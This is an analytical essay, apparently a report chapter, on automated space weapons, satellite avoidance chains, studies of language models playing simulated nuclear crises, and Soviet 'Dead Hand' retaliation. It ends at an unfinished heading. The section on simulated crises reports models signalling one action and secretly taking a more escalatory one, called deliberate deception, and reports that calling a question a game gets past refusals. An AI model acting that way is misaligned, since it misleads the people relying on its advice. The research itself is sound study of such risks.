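When US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced in September 2026 that the US had weapons in orbit, he said only that they were "capable of defending the joint force" against hostile action. *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked for more, he called the phrase "very well thought out" and said he would only repeat it. He did not disclose whether the weapons strike their targets physically, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026). Samson told Smith that Meink might mean jammers, which block radio signals and create no debris. Meink also gave no indication in his statement of how automated the weapons are.

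China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (2026) reported a similar warning in Chinese state media. China has its own counterspace weapons, including lasers that can damage satellites' sensors, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). In 2007 it destroyed one of its weather satellites with a ground-launched missile, which has since led to an operational weapon. The fact sheet also lists the SJ-21, which towed a dead Chinese satellite out of the way in 2022 and could presumably do the same to a working one.

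Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2021. The fact sheet also lists five years between 2017 and 2025 in which Russia put probable prototypes of orbital weapons into low orbit, the latest four in orbits that matched those of US national security satellites. Some Russian satellites release smaller ones, and General Chance Saltzman of the Space Force told The Washington Times (2026) that the last object released may be "more like a bullet". According to the US, Russia is also developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty if placed in orbit.

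These are one rival's descriptions of the others. Samson points out that the US companies publishing tracking data readily discuss Russian and Chinese satellites but not American ones, so the public record probably makes the behaviour look more one-sided than it is. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries developing counterspace weapons, including the United States, and finds that only non-destructive ones have been used in active wars.

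### Why an approach is hard to interpret

A satellite may approach another to repair, refuel, photograph, eavesdrop on or attack it, and the early part of the approach can look the same in each case. In 2025 two Chinese satellites met repeatedly in the geostationary belt, and one manoeuvre used about six years' worth of fuel. Outside analysts think China was testing refuelling, but China never explained the manoeuvres. Flagging them as anomalies would have been correct, but anomaly-detection software could not have determined their purpose.

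The words used to describe satellite manoeuvres add to the problem. When five Chinese satellites flew within a kilometre of one another in low orbit, a US general called it "dogfighting". Samson objects that the term implies hostile intent, which nobody outside China can confirm.

Swope thinks that distance alone is a poor warning sign and that a shared orbital plane is a better one. Two satellites share a plane when their orbits have the same tilt and the same orientation around the Earth, and one can then reach the other with little fuel. Getting into the same plane can be expensive. Tilting a circular orbit by an angle θ requires a change in speed of

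Δv = 2v × sin(θ/2),

where v is the orbital speed, about 7.6 kilometres a second in low orbit. One degree therefore takes about 130 metres a second. Raising an orbit by a kilometre, at the upper end of what Chen and colleagues give for an avoidance manoeuvre, takes about half a metre a second. A satellite that changes its tilt to match another's is very unlikely to be dodging debris.

In May 2026 Russia moved four military satellites close to a commercial radar satellite that supplies Ukraine with images. Swope told CSIS that he could not see how to interpret the move as anything but threatening. He also suggested that Russia might be testing whether its own radars could interfere with the commercial satellite's. The fuel Russia used to move its satellites showed that it was interested in the commercial one, but not whether or when it meant to attack.

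A satellite failure is just as ambiguous, because the cause might be a fault, debris, a solar storm, jamming or a cyberattack. SpaceX reported four satellites that failed before it could dispose of them properly, and it could identify only a "suspected" hardware failure in each case. Outside evidence sometimes helps. When another Starlink satellite failed in December 2025, a photograph taken by a different company's satellite showed that its structure was intact, according to *Starlink's First Space Debris Event* (2026). But a government that had just lost a warning satellite in a crisis might not wait for a photograph. As with false missile warnings, people are more likely to believe the worst explanation when they already expect an attack.

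### How two automated defences could react to each other

Several countries want "bodyguard" satellites to protect their most valuable ones. Suppose one country programs its bodyguard to jam anything that comes within 50 kilometres. A rival's satellite moves inside that distance while avoiding a piece of debris, and the bodyguard jams it. The rival has programmed its own system to treat a lost signal near a foreign satellite as an attack and to jam the suspected source. Both programs have worked as designed, but both governments have now lost contact with a satellite, and each has data suggesting that the other started it.

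There is no public record of a chain of automated reactions between armed forces. The nearest documented case occurred within the Starlink constellation in June 2023, when a Starlink satellite moved to avoid a NASA weather satellite. This brought it closer to a neighbouring Starlink satellite, which also moved. Chen and colleagues traced the chain through 22 steps and found that avoiding one outside object could set off up to 41 more avoidance manoeuvres within the constellation.

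Chen and colleagues use control theory to explain how one satellite's movement can set off a chain of others. Each satellite responded only to its own most urgent risk and tended to leave a little extra room. If each response is 10% larger than the movement that caused it, the disturbance is about eight times as large after 22 steps, but if each is 10% smaller, it shrinks to a tenth. Smaller responses would stop the chain but bring the satellites closer together. They instead propose that each satellite take account of its neighbours on both sides, which made the constellation last eight times as long in their simulation.

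SpaceX can change the software on all its satellites, but rival armed forces would have to agree on compatible rules, or at least tell each other their own rules, which they have reasons to keep secret.

People often have more time to interrupt such an exchange than in missile defence. The Russian satellites took days to reach their new orbits, long enough for officials to consult experts and telephone Moscow. Speed is a stronger argument for automation against a missile from the ground, which can reach low orbit in minutes, and against lasers and jammers, which take effect at once. But a jammer's effects mostly stop when it is switched off, so a defender can usually check before retaliating.

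### Whether force in space is low risk

Emil Michael argued that automatic interception would carry little risk, partly because it would happen in space. The argument has some appeal for satellites, which have no crew, but there are also people in orbit. Debris from Russia's 2021 test endangered the crews of the International Space Station and China's station. More recently, debris damaged the window of a Chinese spacecraft, and China had to launch an empty one in an emergency. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* reports that China also complained to the United Nations that its station had to dodge Starlink satellites twice in 2021, and that the United States replied.

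Debris can also outlast the war that caused it. Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from weapons tests by four countries, and 2,773 of those pieces are still in orbit. Chen and colleagues found that avoiding one piece from the 2021 test led to 27 further manoeuvres by Starlink satellites. Samson thinks the fear of debris has helped deter destructive attacks, though Swope worries that Russia has less to lose in space than others.

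Jamming a satellite creates no debris, but it can still be dangerous because some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A satellite that would detect a nuclear attack may also spot short-range missiles in a regional war, which gives even an enemy with no nuclear plans a reason to blind it. The satellite's owner would know only that it had lost part of its nuclear warning. Cold War treaties barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with the satellites they used to verify arms control. Swope doubts that such a clear rule exists today or that the Pentagon would want one, since naming the satellites that are off limits might suggest that attacking the rest is acceptable.

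People on the ground depend on satellites too. In January 2026 Iran faked the navigation signals that Starlink terminals need and temporarily cut off Iranian citizens using the service. But dependence on satellites can also justify attacking them. Defense One (2026) quotes Whiting's concern that an enemy's constellation could "find, fix, track, and target" US forces. If disabling a satellite stops a missile from hitting a ship, holding fire leads to deaths. Both F and M can therefore be large even when the target has nobody aboard.

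### Moving away, shielding and jamming

Supporters of automation can reply that most defensive measures do no lasting harm. A threatened satellite can move away, close a shutter over its sensor or change its radio frequency. If the threat turns out to be false, the satellite can usually resume work. In these cases F is small, as it is for Starlink, and requiring human approval would add delay for little benefit.

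This is a good argument for ordinary manoeuvres, but it has limits. According to Chen and colleagues, each Starlink satellite has enough fuel for about 350 avoidance manoeuvres. That fuel would last more than seven years at the recent rate of up to 46 manoeuvres a year, but less than a year if an enemy could provoke one every day. A warning satellite cannot watch for launches while its shutter is closed, so an enemy might fake a laser attack just before launching missiles. The satellite could reopen its shutter afterwards, but it would already have missed the launch.

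Moving away can also look aggressive. Whiting wants satellites that manoeuvre often, both to avoid attack and to "gain a position of advantage". A rival who sees such a satellite fire its engine cannot be sure which it is doing.

Jamming differs from all of these because it acts on someone else's satellite. It is reversible in the sense that the signal returns when the jammer stops, but the other side does not know when it will stop or what will follow. A sensible division would let software move and protect its own side's satellites within a fuel limit, require a person's approval before a warning satellite stops observing, and keep a human in the loop for anything that interferes with a foreign satellite.

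General Gagnon of the Space Force thinks defence of this kind is necessary but not enough. "You can't run away from a bully forever," he said, according to TWZ. This is an argument for owning weapons that can attack, but it does not show that software should decide when to use them.

### Avoidance under attack

Debris is not aimed at satellites, and most operators want to avoid a collision as much as SpaceX does. Starlink often has an arrangement with the operators of satellites that pass through its orbits, under which the visiting satellite moves if there is plenty of time and Starlink moves if the encounter is close. During the six months of the report, Starlink moved 1,057 times to avoid a single satellite that SpaceX lists under the People's Republic of China. Avoiding these collisions did not require the operators to trust each other, because neither side would have gained from a crash.

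An attacker would gain from one, and could deliberately create the conditions behind the 22 failures. It could withhold its satellites' positions or report false ones, manoeuvre late, and attack the computers that distribute warnings. SpaceX already complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their predicted orbits nor a way to contact them. An attacker who knew the avoidance threshold could also steer a satellite by approaching it from a chosen side. A failure rate of one in 9,400 against debris is therefore almost no help in estimating the rate against such an opponent.

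Wartime experience so far mostly concerns signals and ground equipment. Russian hackers disabled the ground terminals of the satellite company Viasat in February 2022. SpaceX quickly fixed a problem in Iran. Kari Bingen of CSIS attributes Starlink's resilience to engineers who can adapt its software fast. This is evidence for having skilled people behind an automated system as much as for the automation.

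The United States has recently carried out planned close approaches in orbit with Britain and with France. Allied armed forces could learn more by running their defensive software, disconnected from weapons, during such exercises. For a harder test, they could keep the plan from the defending crew and feed the software false positions for the visiting satellite.

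## Simulated crises played by language models

No government is known to have consulted a general-purpose language model in a nuclear crisis. Nobody therefore has a record of such use comparable to the hundreds of thousands of real manoeuvres by which satellite operators can judge collision-avoidance software. Researchers have instead invented crises in which models either run imaginary states or advise real ones.

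The question is practical because armed forces already use these models for other work. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) notes that the US military used Anthropic's Claude during its January 2026 raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The company xAI has also agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems.

### Early experiments

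Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* in 2024. According to their brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they tested five models, with a single model playing all eight countries in each simulation. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that every model escalated at first, none calmed the conflict over a whole simulation, and the jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and was the only model not trained using people's ratings of model answers. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes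 were rare.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Most later work lacks this comparison with humans. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when the scenario was changed. The blogger skyresearch puts the number of experts at 214 in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*

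### Payne's crisis game

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) describes a longer game. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One imaginary power had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads.

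On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention in public and then chose an action in private. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions with hidden scores that ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Territory shifted towards the side that took the higher-scoring action, roughly in proportion to the gap between the scores, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

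Payne also added accidents. Once a model took any nuclear step, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, its action had a 5 to 15% chance of moving one to three rungs up the ladder. The opponent saw the result but did not know it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

The models differed in how closely their actions matched their announcements. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At levels from a nuclear demonstration to limited nuclear use, it exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. Payne calls this deliberate deception. The game's format encouraged deception by asking for a public signal and a private action separately, but the other two models played in the same format and behaved differently. GPT-5.2 fell short of its announcements more often than it exceeded them, and Gemini's actions matched its signals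 only half the time.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

The table shows how often each model reached each level at least once in a game. Tactical use means a nuclear strike on a military target, and strategic strikes are those on cities.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
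| Threat of strategic strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model led a state only 14 times, so 64% and 86% correspond to 9 and 12 times, a difference too small to rank the models. The general result is firmer, because at least one side reached the level of tactical use in 20 of the 21 games.

News reports widely repeated the 95% figure, and the university's own release caused confusion by using it for two different results. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95% for signalling, while a quotation from Payne gives 95% for tactical use. The study found that both sides signalled in 95% of games and that at least one side reached the tactical level, also in 95%.

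However, the figures for tactical use are somewhat too high. Payne counts the highest level of escalation a model reached, and a threat to destroy cities ranks above a strike on a military target, so a state that made the threat without firing anything counts as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three such threats. The counts also include moves that an accident had raised to a higher level.

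Counting games rather than actions also makes nuclear use look more frequent than it was. Payne lists 28 actions at or above the tactical nuclear level that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also reached that level on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 actions, or 11%.

### Deadlines and concessions

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won. All but one of them ended in an outright win. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in one of the six times it played without a deadline and in all eight times it played with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was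 extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then fired a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

Such a sharp change is unlikely to be due to chance, but the deadline may not be the only cause. Payne used different scenarios for games with and without deadlines, and the ones with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, he told the model that the enemy meant to overthrow its government and that "all options must be considered". In another, he told it that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

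The second of those scenarios, in which each side was told that the other was about to launch a massive nuclear strike, comes closest to the false warnings of the Cold War. In one game, Claude pointed out that its briefing rated the intelligence as only "moderate with significant gaps", and opened by ordering its forces back to where they had started. In another, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, after GPT-5.2 had, by Gemini's account, already used nuclear weapons. Claude's doubt resembles that of the officers who doubted the warnings on their screens in 1979 and 1983, but a single game is not enough to show that it would reliably doubt a false warning.

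Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of the total. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that the models may treat any concession as fatal to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a player who wanted to win had little reason to concede. Players who conceded lost territory unless their opponent conceded as much on the same turn, and several scenarios warned that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack. The game therefore cannot show whether the same models would recommend a compromise that could end a crisis.

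### All-out war by choice and by accident

Three of the models' moves ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one case, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, and an accident raised the move one rung. In the other, it had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident raised the move three rungs.

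Claude's record of no all-out wars was partly luck. It often stopped at threatening cities, two rungs below all-out war. Suppose it made that threat ten times, each with a 10% chance of an accident that was equally likely to escalate it by one, two or three rungs. Each threat would then have a 6.7% chance of becoming all-out war, and the chance of avoiding all-out war all ten times would be about 50%.

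A real accident, such as a lost message or a broken launcher, can stop an attack as well as escalate a crisis, so Payne's rule that accidents only escalate exaggerates the danger in that respect. But the rule does illustrate that a plan that stops just short of catastrophe is safe only if everyone carries it out exactly, whether the adviser who proposed it is a human or a machine.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

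*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, used a very different method. The team wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They put different real countries in the deciding role, varied the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Scale AI sells AI to armed forces, but the results were not favourable to AI.

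In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options made up between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of a model's answers, and nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear force in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

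The country affected the nuclear share more than the wording did. Averaged over the models, the share was 31% when the state was North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Sentences warning that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the variation between countries may be sensible, since their doctrines differ, and models sometimes cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

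All five of a model's runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear option.

These models did not answer at random. If a model gave its usual answer with probability r each time, all five runs would agree with probability r⁵. The observed 43% implies an r of about 84%. That consistency would be tolerable in many office tasks, but an officer who asks once for advice on nuclear weapons would have roughly a one in six chance of getting something other than the model's usual answer, with no way of knowing it.

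A split can also be reasonable, since a group of experts might divide in the same way when two options are nearly equal. Jensen and colleagues did not ask any experts to answer the same questions. Consistency also does not make advice safe, as Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Why the figures differ so much

In a third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models, including some of the newest yet tested in this way. The study presented a crisis as a board game and asked the models to advise on its last move. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and a launch would win at once with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics in the prompt.

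GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so the table compares the same model under three sets of conditions.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | What the figure counts | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through a whole game | Games in which it reached the tactical level at least once | 64% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Single answers | under 2% |
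| Touchent | Choose the last move of a game | Single moves, with the prompt in English | 100% |

Part of the gap between the first two rows is arithmetic. A model that chooses nuclear use with probability q on each turn will do so at least once in n turns with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independent of the other turns, it would use one in 28% of 16-turn games. If the chance were 10%, it would do so in 81%.

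The rest comes from the situation. In Payne's games, an opponent was also escalating, and the side that escalated further gained ground. The benchmark had no scoring. Touchent's test was designed so that launching was the best move, so restraint is more informative than a launch, which mostly shows that the model followed the rules. Some models did show restraint. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs in English when its side was losing, but never when the sides were level or its own was ahead.

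There is therefore no single rate at which language models choose nuclear weapons. Of the three, the benchmark is the best guide to how a model might answer a staff officer's question, because it does not reward force. It is still biased, because four of its five options involve threatening or using force. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 19% of cases, often to suggest a mixture such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

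### Fiction and human players

A model that detects it is in a game may behave as human players do. Peaceful people start wars in board games without anyone concluding that they are dangerous. Touchent found direct evidence that framing matters. Several models refused to answer when he asked plainly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when he called it a game.

This weakens the studies as forecasts of how a model would run a real war, but it is less reassuring about using models for decision support. Officers plan with exercises and hypothetical cases, so much of what they ask a model will look like a game, whether or not a real crisis is under way. A model that is less cautious in exercises could help write plans that people later use in a real crisis, while one that refuses to help during a real crisis would also fail the officers relying on it.

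Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a shorter account of his results, contrasts the models with the taboo against nuclear first use, which has held since 1945. His results show that the taboo did not stop these models in his game, but not that it would have stopped people in the same game. He had no human players, and the real leaders who kept to the taboo were not trying to gain five points of territory. Payne also points out that the record covers only about 80 years, and that the taboo might have broken under pressure that never came. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues is better evidence that models can be more aggressive than experts, but it concerns old models and a crisis without nuclear weapons.

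### How much depends on the prompt

Elbaum and Panter argue that users can control escalation easily. They repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small open model, Mistral 7B, and ran each version ten times. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write down ways to calm the situation before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated the few nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

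The experiment shows that early results came partly from careless set-ups. But if fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, other words can raise it. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, Touchent told the model to write out all its analysis in English, and launches rose from 40% to 93%. When he told it to write the analysis in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, launches were at 37%. Few officers would guess that such an instruction could affect launches, and an organisation could add one to its standard prompt for unrelated reasons.

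A model that escalates less also does not necessarily give better advice. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always recommended giving way would score very well. Lowering a model's randomness also makes it repeat the same answer, so a user can no longer see that two options were nearly tied.

Payne expected newer versions to replace the models he tested soon, and they have. No public study appears to have put the leading models of late 2026 through a simulated nuclear crisis. More capable models could be better at noticing weak intelligence or a foolish deadline, or equally at winning whatever game the prompt describes. The existing results do not settle which, since the two newest Claude models that Touchent tested differed widely. When the sides were level, Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs and Opus 4.6 in none.

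### Language models as advisers

None of these studies measured what people do with a model's advice. A reader could catch a bad recommendation or be swayed by it. People deferred to a robot's random answers in the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, which is a reason to worry that they would be swayed. A language model also gives a fluent argument for its answer, and would argue just as fluently for a different answer on the next run.

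Jensen and colleagues raise the concern that if a model helps draw up a leader's options and includes a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, leaders may come to see such threats as ordinary.

Forecasting is another likely use, and Payne's results give some idea of how well it might work. Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move were close about two-thirds of the time, but 6% of its forecasts, and 11% of GPT-5.2's, fell far below what the opponent then did. Some of these errors came at the decisive moment. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it predicted another threat and lost to an all-out attack. An adviser that is usually right can still get the most important forecast wrong, and an officer who had watched it succeed for weeks would find the error hard to notice.

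Some precautions take little effort. A staff could put the same question to several models many times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and show the leader the spread of answers. If the answers differ, the leader learns that the case is close or that the models are unreliable on it. The staff should test the complete system it will use, including its prompts and documents, because Elbaum and Panter's results and Touchent's show how much a small change can alter the output. It should also ask for the case against each option, so that nobody sees only one recommendation and one argument for it.

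*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that AI would help most by exploring how crises might unfold, rather than by making decisions. The evidence fits this view fairly well. Inconsistent answers are a problem for a leader who asks a model for advice once, but they can help a planner who wants to see many ways a crisis could go wrong, as long as some of them are plausible. However, if nobody ever conceded in the simulated crises, a planner who forgot how the game was scored would draw the wrong lesson.

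### Why this says little about interception

Software that assigns interceptors to missiles uses tracks and probabilities, and does not need to predict what a foreign leader intends or how allies will see a threat. Engineers can also check its output against a known result, which nobody can do for a question such as whether to threaten North Korea.

The results would begin to matter for missile defence if a commander asked a general-purpose model whether a threat had grown enough to justify dropping human approval. The benchmark's questions are much like this one, so the commander should want to know whether the model would give the same answer if asked four more times.

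## Strategic theory and surveys: threats backed by automatic retaliation

Some strategists have considered letting a machine launch nuclear retaliation by itself, which goes further than having a language model advise a leader who still makes the decision. A government might want automatic retaliation because a threat is easier to believe if nobody can call it off, and because a machine can retaliate after an attack has killed the people who would have given the order.

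### Schelling on commitment and risk

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the first reason in the 1960s. When two states could each destroy the other even after being struck first, a threat to use nuclear weapons is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to make him stop. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can do something similar by throwing his steering wheel out of the car.

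A launch system that nobody can stop would be the nuclear version of a driver throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. War on the Rocks cites Schelling's idea of a "little black box" that responds by itself. The more automatic the system is, the less reason an enemy has to test whether its owner would retaliate.

Such a threat need not be certain to work. Suppose a state would gain G by crossing a rival's red line and lose L if the rival answered with nuclear weapons, and that it puts the chance of that answer at q. It does better to hold back if

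q > G/(G + L).

If L is 99 times G, a chance of just over 1% is enough. But a machine might also launch by mistake when nobody has crossed the line. If the chance of that is a, the state does better to hold back only if

(q − a) × L > (1 − q) × G.

With the same L and G, a machine with a 2% chance of launching after a crossing would deter the rival if it never launched otherwise. It would not deter the rival if it also had a 1.5% chance of launching by mistake when no one had crossed, because holding back would then reduce the chance of a launch by only half a percentage point. But if the owner promises to switch the machine off once the rival gives in, the risk of an accident becomes a reason to give in quickly, as it is for the second climber.

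### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The second reason mattered more in Moscow. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet system, told Daily Kos (2009) that in the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could respond. NATO was then preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews in which virtually all the former officials said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first.

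The most careful account of what the Soviet Union built comes from Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. It describes these steps:

1. In peacetime, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If the warning system reported an attack, the General Staff's duty officer set up a call that probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command". This did not order a launch. It opened the channels that could carry such an order, and it authorised a reserve command post to give one under certain conditions.
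3. The General Staff waited for proof, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders who were still alive could then order retaliation or decide against it.
4. The reserve post could act only after it had confirmed the explosions and established that both the leaders and the General Staff's main command post were lost.
5. Command missiles would then take off and transmit the launch order directly to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

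Strictly speaking, Perimeter is the communication system in the last step, but many writers use the name, or "Dead Hand", for the whole arrangement. People remained part of it to the end. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, there were three duty officers in the bunker, but nobody outside Russia knows how free they were to refuse.

Other accounts describe a more automatic system. The Independent reported the findings of Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who had interviewed Russian scientists involved in developing it. According to Blair, once the Kremlin had activated the system, sensors would launch the command missiles by themselves. US intelligence observed a test on 13 November 1984 in which the Soviet Union launched a command missile and fired an SS-18 by remote control. The test is good evidence that the missiles could relay a launch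 order, but it doesn't show that the system could issue one without a human.

Podvig's documents may explain the disagreement. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a crisis and announced to the enemy. The idea did not get enough support among the leaders, and the system never ran that way. The documents are better evidence than recollections alone, though Podvig warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary.

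The system's present status is also uncertain. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) reports that Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has described it as improved and working. When The Moscow Times (2020) covered Vladimir Putin's call to keep upgrading nuclear command, it attributed its description of Perimeter only to "reports". Media claims that Perimeter now uses AI remain unconfirmed.

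The Soviet Union never tried to explain these procedures to the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from an objection in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, that a secret machine deters nobody. Even a secret system gives leaders less reason to launch on the first warning, if they trust it to retaliate after they are dead. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Because the reserve post waited for explosions, a satellite error like the one Petrov dealt with could not have set it off. It could have failed in other ways, and RAND, a US research organisation, lists a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

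### The proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, argued in 2019 that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond to an attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six. They considered building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking first if intelligence indicated an imminent attack, and placing American missiles close to rivals so that those rivals would be equally short of time. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, pick the matching response from those the president had chosen in advance, and order it.

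This would be riskier than Perimeter, because the software would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons without waiting for explosions. False alarms like those of 1979 and 1980 could therefore trigger it.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) added some safeguards. In manual mode, the system would only show the president the response he had chosen for the most similar scenario. In a crisis, he could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy he had done so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on an assessment before passing it on, and a person would step in if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin also oppose using general AI in the system.

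They are right that choosing responses in peacetime would help, since by their account a president would have less than ten minutes to decide and does not take part in nuclear exercises. But manual mode already provides that benefit. The agreement rule is weaker than it looks, because algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks may share the same mistakes. If the algorithms disagreed during a real attack, the decision would return to a president with even less time.

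Lowther (2019) acknowledged in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the response was "mostly critical". In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputed the premise. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ICBM, so it gives leaders more time, although they would not know where it would land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo threatens coastal cities but cannot reach inland targets such as an Air Force base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real but old danger, and some American missile submarines are always at sea and able to retaliate.

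O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with an enemy that was feeding it false data and destroying its sensors. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go at champion level, but a Go player always knows where the pieces are. O'Brien suggested cheaper ways to keep a president in command, such as mobile command posts, an aircraft that can refuel in flight, or sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if the government is gone. Such a letter also sets down a decision in advance, but a person opens it and can judge whether it still makes sense.

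Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, called himself as strong a supporter of military AI as anyone, but made an exception for nuclear command and control, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He has kept to that view in retirement, writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that only human leaders should make launch decisions. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, were more worried that jokes about the Terminator films were crowding out serious debate about other uses of AI in nuclear command.

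### Surveys of the British public and Parliament

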